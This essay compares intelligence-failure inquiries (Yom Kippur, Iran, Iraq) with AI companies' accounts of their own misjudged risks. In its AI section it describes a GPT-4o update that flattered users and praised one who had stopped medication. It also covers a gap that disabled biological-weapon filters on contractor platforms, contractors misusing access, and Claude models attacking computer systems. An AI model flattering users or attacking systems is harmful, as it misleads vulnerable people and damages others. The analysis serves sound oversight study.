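Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched their armies gather at the borders, but the day before the attack it still rated war as unlikely. Its analysts assumed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel and counter the Israeli air force, and that Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt. This assumption, known as "the Concept", led them to interpret the Egyptian buildup as an exercise.

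The Concept had once described Egyptian policy well, but in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without waiting for the new weapons. According to Jervis, Sadat wanted enough fighting to convince Israel that the situation couldn't continue and to bring in the United States as a mediator. He didn't think this required a great military victory.

The government appointed a commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission blamed military intelligence for clinging to the Concept and for promising the army advance warning of any attack. It also learned that a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, had written days before the war that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior hadn't passed the report on. The commission recommended removing the head of military intelligence and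 the chief of staff, David Elazar, but cleared Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan of direct responsibility. Meir resigned soon afterward amid public anger.

Elazar's part in the failure is more complicated than this verdict suggests, because an apparent false alarm in May 1973 had made it harder for him to challenge the estimate that proved wrong in October. The political scientist Richard Betts, citing the historian Michael Handel, reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. Elazar had taken the danger in May seriously, and he lost credibility when no attack came. He later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

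Fifty years later, on October 7, 2023, Israel was surprised again when attackers from Gaza led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military began publishing its own inquiries in February 2025. Its investigators found that officers had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its abilities for years. The officers thought Hamas was deterred and didn't want a full-scale war, and they expected to get a warning if this changed.

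The military had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass attack but considered it unrealistic. It had prepared for ground attacks at no more than eight points along the border, but Hamas attacked at about sixty. During the night before the attack, officers noticed unusual signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, but accepted harmless explanations for them.

In both cases, people inside the system had considered the danger and dismissed it, so it wasn't an unknown factor. The main fault was in the risk model. In 1973 the analysts kept a belief about Egypt after its policy had changed. In 2023 the officers misjudged capabilities as well as intentions. A prepared defense could have limited the damage from either error, but the army expected a warning and kept too few troops ready. The military's inquiries didn't examine the government's policy toward Hamas, so they can't show how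 much political decisions contributed to the failure.

### Iran, 1978

In November 1977 a CIA publication gave the Shah of Iran "an excellent chance to rule into the next decade". Protests grew throughout 1978, and he left the country in January 1979. The CIA asked Jervis to investigate its analysis, and he wrote the report with John Devlin. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, distinguished three meanings of intelligence failure:

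1. Events didn't match the estimate.
2. Evidence of the danger was available, but the analysts didn't recognize it.
3. The analysts made errors that the people relying on them could fairly expect them to avoid.

They found that the CIA had failed in the first two senses, but gave no short answer about the third, which is the only one that resembles the substitution test's comparison with careful analysts. A reviewer who finds an overlooked report has shown a failure in the second sense, but still has to show that missing it was unreasonable.

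The analysts were confident in the Shah mainly because they expected him to use force if the protests became serious, and they expected the opposition to split. Almost nothing short of the regime's collapse could have contradicted either belief. If the Shah didn't crack down, the analysts concluded that the situation wasn't yet serious. If the opposition stayed united one month, they could still expect it to split the next. The two beliefs also conflicted, since a crackdown would probably have united the opposition.

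Devlin and Jervis thought the CIA should have warned its readers that evidence against these beliefs would probably arrive only when the crisis was far advanced. They also recommended that analysts make explicit predictions. Events that would have been unthinkable a year earlier occurred in Iran over several months, but they came one at a time, so analysts without a written prediction could easily overlook the growing gap between events and their expectations.

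The CIA's working methods made the problem worse. Analysts spent most of their time summarizing the latest news, and nobody wrote a paper on whether protesters could overthrow the government. Few people worked on Iran, and they seldom reviewed one another's arguments or talked to outside experts. They also had almost no contact with the opposition or ordinary Iranians. Devlin and Jervis found no evidence that analysts had distorted their judgments to support American policy, though they couldn't rule out that the policy had subtly influenced them.

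The people who took the protests most seriously were mainly those who had long considered the Shah weak. Devlin and Jervis suspected that many of these people had wrongly predicted his downfall before. Being right in 1978 therefore didn't prove that they were better analysts, since they could have been right just by repeating the same prediction until it came true.

Even with better methods, the CIA probably couldn't have recognized the danger much before September 1978. It concluded in early November that the Shah might fall, so the avoidable delay may have been about two months. Parts of the government seem to have noticed the trouble earlier. The *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence* describes two daily intelligence publications that were warning of serious unrest by that spring. *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* (Connelly, Hicks and colleagues, 2021),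 a software analysis of large numbers of diplomatic documents, found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but didn't at first stress how serious they were. Both findings suggest that the facts reached Washington without a clear explanation of what they meant.

An earlier warning might not have changed the outcome. Jervis argues that the United States had little influence over the causes of the revolution, and that its government was too divided to agree on a policy.

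### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, partly because of such judgments. Inspectors then found no stockpiles or active programs.

Two pieces of evidence had been especially influential. Iraq was secretly importing aluminum tubes, which a CIA analyst concluded were for enriching uranium but were actually for artillery rockets. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball also made up a story about mobile laboratories for producing biological weapons. German intelligence controlled access to him, and only one American official met him before the war. The analysts interpreted this evidence in light of the record of Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden weapons programs from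 inspectors and obstructed later inspections.

Several official inquiries examined the failure, including one by the US Senate Intelligence Committee, one led by Lord Butler in Britain and a US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The table compares their explanations with Jervis's.

| Reviewers | Main explanation |
|---|---|
| Senate committee (2004) | Poor analysis, "group think", weak management and too little intelligence |
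| Butler (2004) | Unreliable sources, and overreaction to having underestimated Iraq before 1991 |
| Silberman and Robb (2005) | Too little good intelligence, serious errors of analysis, and failure to disclose how much depended on assumptions |
| Jervis (2010) | A plausible conclusion, stated with too much certainty and without proper testing |

All of them thought the agencies had expressed too much certainty. Jervis differs mainly in thinking that good analysis would have made the estimate less certain but probably wouldn't have led to the opposite conclusion. He compares the evidence to a legal case strong enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction. He thinks responsible analysts would have said that Iraq probably had active programs and perhaps a small stockpile, and that they based this belief more on Iraq's past behavior than on recent evidence.

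Jervis mainly argues that the truth about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was less plausible than the mistaken belief that Saddam still had them. Saddam had strong reasons to want these weapons and no obvious reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. In fact, he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he still had them. Iraqi scientists couldn't account for some missing anthrax because they were afraid to tell him they had dumped it near one of his palaces. Jervis notes that nobody, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, proposed an explanation close to this before the war.

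Small errors can make analysts too certain. Those assessing Iraq's weapons programs overestimated how many independent sources they had, because CIA officers described the same source differently in different reports. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that Iraq has a weapons program, then receives three reports, each three times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to about 98%. If all three repeat one person's claim, it should rise only to about 82%, which is much less certain but still makes a program much more likely than not.

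Silberman and Robb put more emphasis on the failure to consider an alternative. They wrote that failing to conclude that Saddam had ended his programs was one thing, but "not even considering it as a possibility is another." Jervis agrees that this was a serious failure, but doubts that anyone would have found the alternative credible. He thinks Silberman and Robb, like Butler, hinted that the original conclusion was reasonable but still gave the impression that another explanation fitted the evidence better.

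If Jervis is right, the error had two causes. A faulty risk model explains why the agencies were too certain, but their mistaken belief that programs probably existed counts mostly as surprise, because better analysis of the same evidence wouldn't have corrected it. More evidence might have helped, but Jervis says it is hard to know how much the agencies could have collected by trying harder to recruit spies in Iraq during the 1990s.

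Chance also affected how bad the failure was. The biological estimate depended heavily on Curveball, and the nuclear estimate on the CIA analyst who first assessed the tubes. Jervis thinks the agencies would probably have made much less alarming judgments without these two people. He still blames the agencies, because a sound system should cope with one dishonest source and one overconfident expert.

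### The dispute about political pressure

Many people believe the agencies told the Bush administration what it wanted to hear. Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that the agencies' public assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002, and that long-standing weaknesses in the system don't easily explain the sudden change. Jervis replies that much of the change followed new information. Curveball's reports began arriving in 2000, and the CIA misidentified the tubes in the spring of 2001, before the agencies came under significant pressure.

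He also tests the explanation with comparisons. If pressure had caused the error, intelligence agencies in countries that opposed the war should have done better, but they also believed that Iraq had weapons programs. American agencies should also have given in on other questions. Instead, they resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working closely with al-Qaeda, and they warned that governing Iraq after an invasion would be difficult.

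Pressure may have had more effect later. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no weapons programs, but neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their estimates. Butler called this lack of interest "odd". Jervis suspects that the analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they realized that war was coming. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) goes further, arguing that political pressure made the estimates more certain and prevented a reassessment. The two accounts are partly compatible, because pressure can keep analysts from revising a belief even if it didn't lead them to form it.

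Politicians also exaggerated the estimates in public. Herring (2014) and a co-author concluded that the British government's published dossier on Iraq deliberately claimed more certainty than the intelligence warranted. A reviewer who read only the dossier would blame the analysts for some exaggeration that others added.

It is also unclear how much the estimates influenced the decision to invade. Jervis thinks that once President Bush had begun moving toward war, a more cautious estimate wouldn't have stopped him. It might have changed the minds of reluctant supporters, such as Secretary of State Colin Powell and some American and British legislators, and so made the war harder to launch. Levi (2004) adds in *Uncertainty and WMD* that even perfect analysis wouldn't have made the right decision obvious. The faulty risk model may therefore have been a serious failure without being the main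 cause of the war.

### Asking what evidence should exist

Jervis recommends a test that both the analysts and the official inquiries neglected. An analyst asks what else should be true if a belief is correct, then checks for it, rather than asking only whether the evidence fits the belief. He compares this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence shows that it knew the intruder.

To enrich uranium, Iraq needed other centrifuge parts as well as tubes, but the agencies had no evidence that it was looking for them. Making biological weapons in trucks would normally involve safety precautions, and nobody had seen any. People who would probably have known about such programs hadn't noticed any. CIA officers seldom asked their sources what they had *not* seen, and the few negative reports that reached analysts didn't appear in the finished estimates.

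Suppose an analyst believes there is an 80% chance that Iraq has a weapons program. Inspectors search the most suspicious sites and find nothing. If the inspectors had a 70% chance of finding a real program, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 55%. But an analyst who assumes that Iraq could hide a program perfectly will stay at 80%, because the inspectors would find nothing either way. The American and British agencies came close to making this assumption. They treated Iraqi deception as a fact, so each failed search seemed to confirm how well Iraq was hiding its weapons.

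The second part of the test is to ask whether the same evidence would exist if the belief were false. The agencies were suspicious because Iraq was buying the tubes through intermediaries. But UN sanctions also banned Iraq from importing such tubes for ordinary rockets, and Iraq often used front companies to buy legitimate goods, so the secrecy was weak evidence of a nuclear program. Analysts similarly associated certain tanker trucks with chemical weapons without considering that the trucks might also accompany conventional weapons.

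The test has limits, because some weapons programs are secret. Western agencies failed for years to discover that the Soviet Union had continued its biological weapons program after signing a treaty banning it. Missing evidence counts against a belief only to the extent that a search would probably have found it. In Iraq's case, the test would have shown analysts how much they were relying on a theory about deception and where to look for evidence that could contradict it, though Jervis doesn't claim it would have revealed the truth.

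### Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

Betts argued in 1978 that better organization can't prevent intelligence failures. He described many sources of error as "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies". An agency can remove a curable fault without much harm to its other work, but in a dilemma, reducing one kind of error increases another.

An essay published by E-International Relations summarizes the three obstacles he identified. The evidence is ambiguous, because there is either too little of it or too much that conflicts. Analysts respond with cautious, ambivalent judgments, which leave leaders free to pick whichever part suits them. And reforms fade, because they cost time and money and seem less useful as the last failure recedes. Betts also thought that the usual remedies create new problems:

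| Remedy | Intended benefit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | Fewer missed attacks | It is expensive, and people stop responding to warnings |
| Present several competing views | Leaders hear the alternatives | Leaders can choose the view they already prefer |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | Somebody challenges the consensus | People dismiss the objections as a routine exercise |
| Merge agencies | Better coordination | New problems appear, and rivalries tend to return |

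Kent made a similar argument against worst-case estimates in 1964. An analyst who predicts every possible disaster can't be blamed for missing one, but leaders will either stop listening or take drastic action without good reason.

Lessons from different failures can also conflict. A Senate committee found that the 1974 Cyprus crisis went unforeseen partly because American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Betts points out that the opposite error caused much of the failure in October 1973, when officials disregarded warning signs because they contradicted finished analysis. An agency that learned only from the Cyprus case would be more likely to repeat the 1973 error.

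After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed several new institutions, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. Betts lists an American equivalent for each proposal. The United States had also failed to predict the war, so such institutions aren't enough to prevent surprise. They could still be useful, since they might have prevented other failures.

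Betts argues that leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, usually make the most serious mistakes. In October 1964 the American diplomat George Ball wrote a long memorandum against escalating the Vietnam War, and President Johnson escalated it anyway. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found a similar pattern over Iraq. Policymakers accepted the mistaken analysis of Iraq's weapons but gave little attention to the correct analysis of its politics and culture.

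Reviewers disagree about whether September 11 fits this pattern. The E-International Relations essay calls it mainly a policy failure, because both President Clinton and President Bush had received clear warnings about al-Qaeda. Peterson (2009), in *US Intelligence Support to Decision Making*, calls it an intelligence failure, because the agencies didn't discover the plot despite having plenty of relevant information. The two sources are partly judging different estimates, since the agencies had recognized the general threat but hadn't identified the particular attack.

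Dismissing an estimate doesn't prove that leaders made a bad choice, because they receive conflicting advice and have to reject some of it. Betts notes that even the CIA, which was often pessimistic about bombing North Vietnam, sometimes gave more hopeful assessments. Leaders who sincerely disbelieve a correct estimate have a faulty risk model of their own.

### Replies from supporters of reform

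Smith draws a more hopeful lesson from Cuba. Kent knew about most of the common mental traps and warned against several, but his office still relied on an untested assumption. Smith concludes that awareness isn't enough and that analysts need structured techniques, such as listing their assumptions and comparing the evidence for competing hypotheses. Kent preferred a single best judgment, but since the 1990s American policymakers have increasingly asked analysts to describe unlikely outcomes that would have serious effects.

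Jervis agrees that analysis can improve, though he doubts that better analysis would have produced the right answer about Iraq. He and Devlin recommended that the CIA regularly present alternative explanations with the evidence for and against each, and have colleagues review one another's work, so that analysts have to explain their reasoning. They added that the case for these practices shouldn't depend on the usual view having been wrong about Iran, because the usual view is normally closer to the truth than most alternatives.

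Other reformers want larger changes. Kerr and colleagues, all former senior intelligence officers, wrote that only fundamental changes in everyday work would improve quality. Peterson considers the reforms made after September 11 and Iraq useful but insufficient, because agencies still mostly answer the questions leaders already have instead of raising new ones.

Betts accepts that modest reforms can reduce the number of errors, so the disagreement is mainly about how much they can achieve. Reducing some errors means increasing others. If analysts issue warnings on weaker evidence, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Other errors can be reduced without this trade-off. An analyst who learns that three reports came from the same person, for example, becomes more accurate without raising more false alarms. Training and teamwork also reduced errors in forecasting tournaments,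 which suggests that some faults can be corrected.

Case studies provide little evidence about which reforms work. After failing to foresee the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit to challenge its assessments. Hamas's attack in 2023 still surprised Israel, so such a unit can fail, but this doesn't show whether the unit had prevented other mistakes. To find out, somebody would have to compare many estimates made with and without such a unit.

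### What case studies can't show

Most of these investigations had political stakes. Jervis describes how American politicians in both parties benefited from blaming the agencies for Iraq. Democrats who had voted for the war could say that faulty intelligence had misled them, and the Bush administration could present itself as a victim of the same mistake. Aldrich's *Whitehall and the Iraq War* (2005) counts four British inquiries in twelve months. An essay published by the British Academy argues that the government held two of them reluctantly, in response to the suicide of a weapons expert and President Bush's decision to order an American inquiry.

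An inquiry's scope can also determine whom it blames. According to War on the Rocks, a website about national security, the US Senate reported separately on the intelligence about Iraq and on how politicians had used it, while Sir John Chilcot's later British inquiry examined both together. Investigators who look only at the analysts can't conclude that the leaders were at fault. Reviewers may also have their own interests. Kent was defending his own office, the Israeli military investigated itself, and Jervis had worked as a consultant for the CIA.

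Hindsight affects even careful reviewers. Devlin and Jervis acknowledged that they had read the reports on Iran in a coherent order, knowing how events ended, while the analysts had received them in fragments and worked to daily deadlines. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) argues that if Iraq had turned out to have active programs, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain or had failed to examine their assumptions. He also claims that better analysts would probably have reached the same answer in 2002, but nobody can test this, so the claim depends on his reading of the evidence.

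The most basic problem is that investigators choose these cases because they ended badly, which social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. The Senate committee blamed "group think" for the Iraq estimate, but Jervis suspects that analysts agree just as often when they are right. If so, agreement can't explain why they were wrong. Reviewing only failures can also make a reasonably accurate agency look incompetent. When researchers scored all of the predictions made by Canadian analysts, the analysts proved to be good forecasters.

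Comparisons within a case can partly make up for this. Jervis used them when he asked whether agencies under less political pressure had made the same error. He and Devlin suggested comparing the CIA's analysis of Iran with its analysis of similar countries where it had better contacts with the opposition, and of countries where it had wrongly predicted that a government would fall. They also proposed reviewing some of the agency's successes to see whether the analysts had used better methods or had been lucky.

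## What AI companies have said about their own wrong judgments

When a safety judgment at an AI company proves wrong, the main evidence is often an account the company chose to publish, whereas official inquiries into intelligence failures could usually demand documents and question witnesses. OpenAI has explained why it released an update that flattered users, and Anthropic has explained why it underestimated a risk from biological weapons. Both accounts are detailed enough for a reviewer to try the substitution test.

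### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the AI model then used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT telling a user that it was proud of them after the user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

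OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see from early usage that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

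OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good | Not reliably, because they weren't broad or deep enough |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Poorly, because people often like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was "slightly" off | Partly, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
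| A dedicated sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | Yes |

OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to decide whether some testers' unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

That phrase could describe either a bad choice by OpenAI or a faulty risk model. OpenAI published no estimate from before the release, but it says it went ahead because trial users had responded well. This suggests its staff took the users' approval as a sign that the model was fine, which is an error in the risk model.

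Some invented figures show how much this error could matter. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the update was seriously sycophantic, and that testers were three times as likely to feel uneasy if it was. Their unease should raise the chance to 25%. If OpenAI believed that a sycophantic model was only half as likely to do well with users, the good trial result would lower the chance to 14%. But if users like a sycophantic model just as much as a sound one, the result isn't evidence either way, and the chance stays at 25%. If a bad release does five times as much harm as a delay, OpenAI should delay when the chance of serious sycophancy is above 20%, so misreading the trial would reverse the decision.

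OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy first, and its choice looks worse if testing would have been easier than a long delay. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for this purpose, one from Anthropic, and cites 2023 research by Anthropic on how human preferences can favor sycophantic answers.

OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and had written in its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but OpenAI hadn't made that work part of its release process.

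OpenAI may not have been able to predict how the training changes would interact, but it could have measured the result once it had trained the combined model. A short trial couldn't show how months of flattery would affect people. OpenAI adds that it hadn't fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. But OpenAI was in a better position than anyone else to notice that change. Very little of the error therefore looks like irreducible surprise.

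The testers' unease is harder to judge, even though it seems like a clear warning now. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year and doesn't say how often testers felt similarly about the others. A reviewer would need the testers' notes on all the updates to find out how strong a warning this reaction was.

Georgetown Law suggests haste as another cause. OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers in the year before the update, and two weeks before it the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. If staff were in a hurry and skipped a test they knew they needed, that would be a bad choice. But the timing alone doesn't show that haste affected this release.

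OpenAI promised to fix both causes. It said it would add sycophancy tests, which should improve its risk model. It also said it would let concerns about behavior block a release even when the numbers look good, which would change how it decides. It planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

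### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its AI models "very low but not negligible". The company's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low". The higher rating could mean that the February estimate was mistaken, that later events had made it out of date, or that Anthropic had become less certain.

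For misalignment, Anthropic mainly gave the third explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because it was less sure of its arguments, though it thought they "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

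Doubt about an argument can be a good reason to raise a risk estimate. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If there is a 2% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If incidents elsewhere raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 0.6%, though nobody has found a flaw in the argument. The February estimate was still mistaken if careful analysts would have had the same doubts then, which depends partly on whether Anthropic could have discovered the incidents sooner.

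The two ratings also don't measure quite the same thing, which could explain part of the change. The February rating was mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, while the August one was about two more capable models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. In February Anthropic included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August definition excludes honest mistakes.

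thezvi thinks "low" is the least that the evidence supports and would lean toward "medium". One of Anthropic's supporting claims was that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and thezvi argues that the total can't be lower than one of its parts. But thezvi also notes that Anthropic has no strict definitions of these words, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Anthropic's own staff disagreed too. The company had Mythos 5 review a draft using internal messages and documents, and the resulting review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides.

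### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic did treat a different February rating as mistaken. It had rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it wrote that the risk in February had been "low".

The reason was a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

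In its February report, Anthropic listed manual vetting of users with exemptions from its classifiers as one of its safeguards. But thousands of contractors had an exemption that the assessors didn't know about. Anthropic later explained that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

If this explanation is right, the cause was a findable unknown factor. The gap already existed when Anthropic wrote the February report, so later events didn't make the rating wrong, and Anthropic could have listed every route to the models to see which ones to check. The classifier logs wouldn't have shown the gap directly, because the setting had turned the classifiers off. But the lack of log entries was a possible clue, since some contractors were deliberately trying to get dangerous answers and a working classifier should have recorded many blocked requests. Jervis thought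 analysts should have looked for this kind of missing evidence in the case of Iraq.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses.

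Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public. The search supports this, but reading 30 of the 378 exercise transcripts without finding misuse doesn't rule out misuse in a few dozen of the others, and Sonnet 5 may have missed some conversations.

Anthropic was still right to raise its February rating, because the assessors had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. Anthropic also wrote that this discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about. It described a second problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

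### Precautions against dangers that may not have existed

These failures came from too little protection. AI companies have also taken precautions without knowing whether they needed them.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that could continue a text in convincing English. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Many researchers called the delay an overreaction. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Systems far more capable than GPT-2 are now in everyday use.

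Later events give some evidence about OpenAI's estimate of the danger from GPT-2. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and OpenAI released its version that November. No known wave of serious misuse followed, which suggests that the danger was small. But misuse of generated text is hard to detect, and OpenAI's delay in releasing the model may have given people time to prepare.

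Even if OpenAI overestimated the danger, its decision may have been sound. A nine-month delay had fairly small downsides, so even a small probability of serious harm could justify it. OpenAI had said in February that it wasn't sure the decision was right and described it as an experiment in how to publish such research. Since OpenAI gave no probability of misuse, nobody can calculate a Brier score for its forecast.

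Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Its rules required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out. The model had done better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". Besides the classifiers, it planned measures such as access controls, monitoring conversations after they took place, and rewards for people who found ways around the filters.

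Part of this judgment is easier to check than OpenAI's, because Opus 4 either had the relevant abilities in May 2025 or didn't, while misuse of GPT-2 depended on what people did after its release. Researchers could still run Opus 4 without safeguards and measure how much it helps people with realistic tasks. They might disagree about the result, since reviewers can differ over thresholds even when they agree about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a different warning threshold.

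If such a test showed that Opus 4 had been below the threshold, that wouldn't make the safeguards a mistake. Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't rule the danger out, so a reviewer would apply the substitution test to that claim. The downsides to weigh against the danger included the work of building the safeguards and any legitimate requests the classifiers blocked.

The classifier gap accidentally left contractors using the protected models without a biological filter for eleven months, and Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. This is slight evidence that the classifiers weren't preventing frequent attempts by ordinary users. It is much weaker evidence about the rare, determined attackers the classifiers were mainly meant to stop. The evidence is also limited because the contractors were doing assigned work and most of their conversations were short.

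### Looking for failures nobody predicted

OpenAI's testers missed sycophancy partly because the release process included no test for it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to find problems that nobody has thought to test for.

The method uses an AI model to read past conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse. The model then assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence. It groups the problems it finds so that staff can see which ones recur.

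Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the code deleted all of their data. Sheahan also found that the method could identify known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone, without instructions on what to look for.

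A doubled rate can still leave many false leads. If 2% of ordinary conversations and 4% of those with a worsening mood contained a violation, 24 out of every 25 conversations picked out would contain none. The second step is therefore essential, and it needs a capable AI model. In a test against human experts' ratings, GPT-5 found real problems more accurately than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models. Sheahan concludes that even fairly recent models weren't good enough for this work. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not using the method in April 2025, before GPT-5 existed, but it could already have run an ordinary sycophancy test.

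The method might also have worked poorly for the GPT-4o update, because people who enjoy flattery may not become upset until much later, if at all. The classifier gap would have been even harder to find this way, since a contractor who got a dangerous answer would have had no reason to complain. Companies need other checks for failures that please the user, such as tests of whether ChatGPT's answers change to match the user's opinion, or regular attempts to trigger every filter on every platform.

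Because the method uses real conversations, it can help a company end a failure sooner but can't prevent the first harm. It could also help in a later review by showing when a problem first appeared. The company could have found a complaint that had been common for months, but if the complaint began only after the release, the reviewer would have to look elsewhere for an earlier warning.

### How far to trust a company's explanation

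Companies have reasons to protect themselves when they explain a failure. In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), James Bettman and Barton Weitz analyzed letters to shareholders from 181 corporate annual reports. Companies were more likely to attribute bad results than good ones to causes that were external, temporary and outside their control. *The Justification of Organizational Performance* (1983), by Barry Staw and two co-authors, found a similar self-serving pattern in letters from 81 companies. Such explanations were associated with later rises in share prices, so investors may have believed them.

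Executives could have shown this pattern without lying. A company plans to succeed, so its managers may see success as the result of the plan and failure as an interruption from outside. Tetlock's experts likewise cited outside shocks mainly after their forecasts had failed.

An admission of fault is therefore better evidence of the cause than an explanation that blames something external. Suppose a company would admit an internal fault 40% of the time when there was one and 5% of the time when there wasn't, and would otherwise blame something external. An admission then multiplies the odds of an internal fault by eight. Blaming something external multiplies the odds of an external cause by only about 1.6, because the company would usually do that either way.

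By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for their accounts. OpenAI admitted that its release process had no test for sycophancy and that it had overruled its testers' doubts. Anthropic disclosed a gap that outsiders might never have discovered, and corrected a rating it had already published. OpenAI also wrote that it "can't predict every issue", which is true but doesn't excuse missing a problem it had already discussed.

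An admission can still be incomplete. Admitting that a test was missing is less embarrassing than admitting that a manager ignored a warning, and a company that admits a fault it can fix may seem more competent than one that can't explain what happened. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the GPT-4o update, what standard it had to meet and what internal documents showed about the risk. The answers would help show whether OpenAI had made a bad choice. After Claude models attacked real computer systems in a series of incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether anybody had warned it beforehand.

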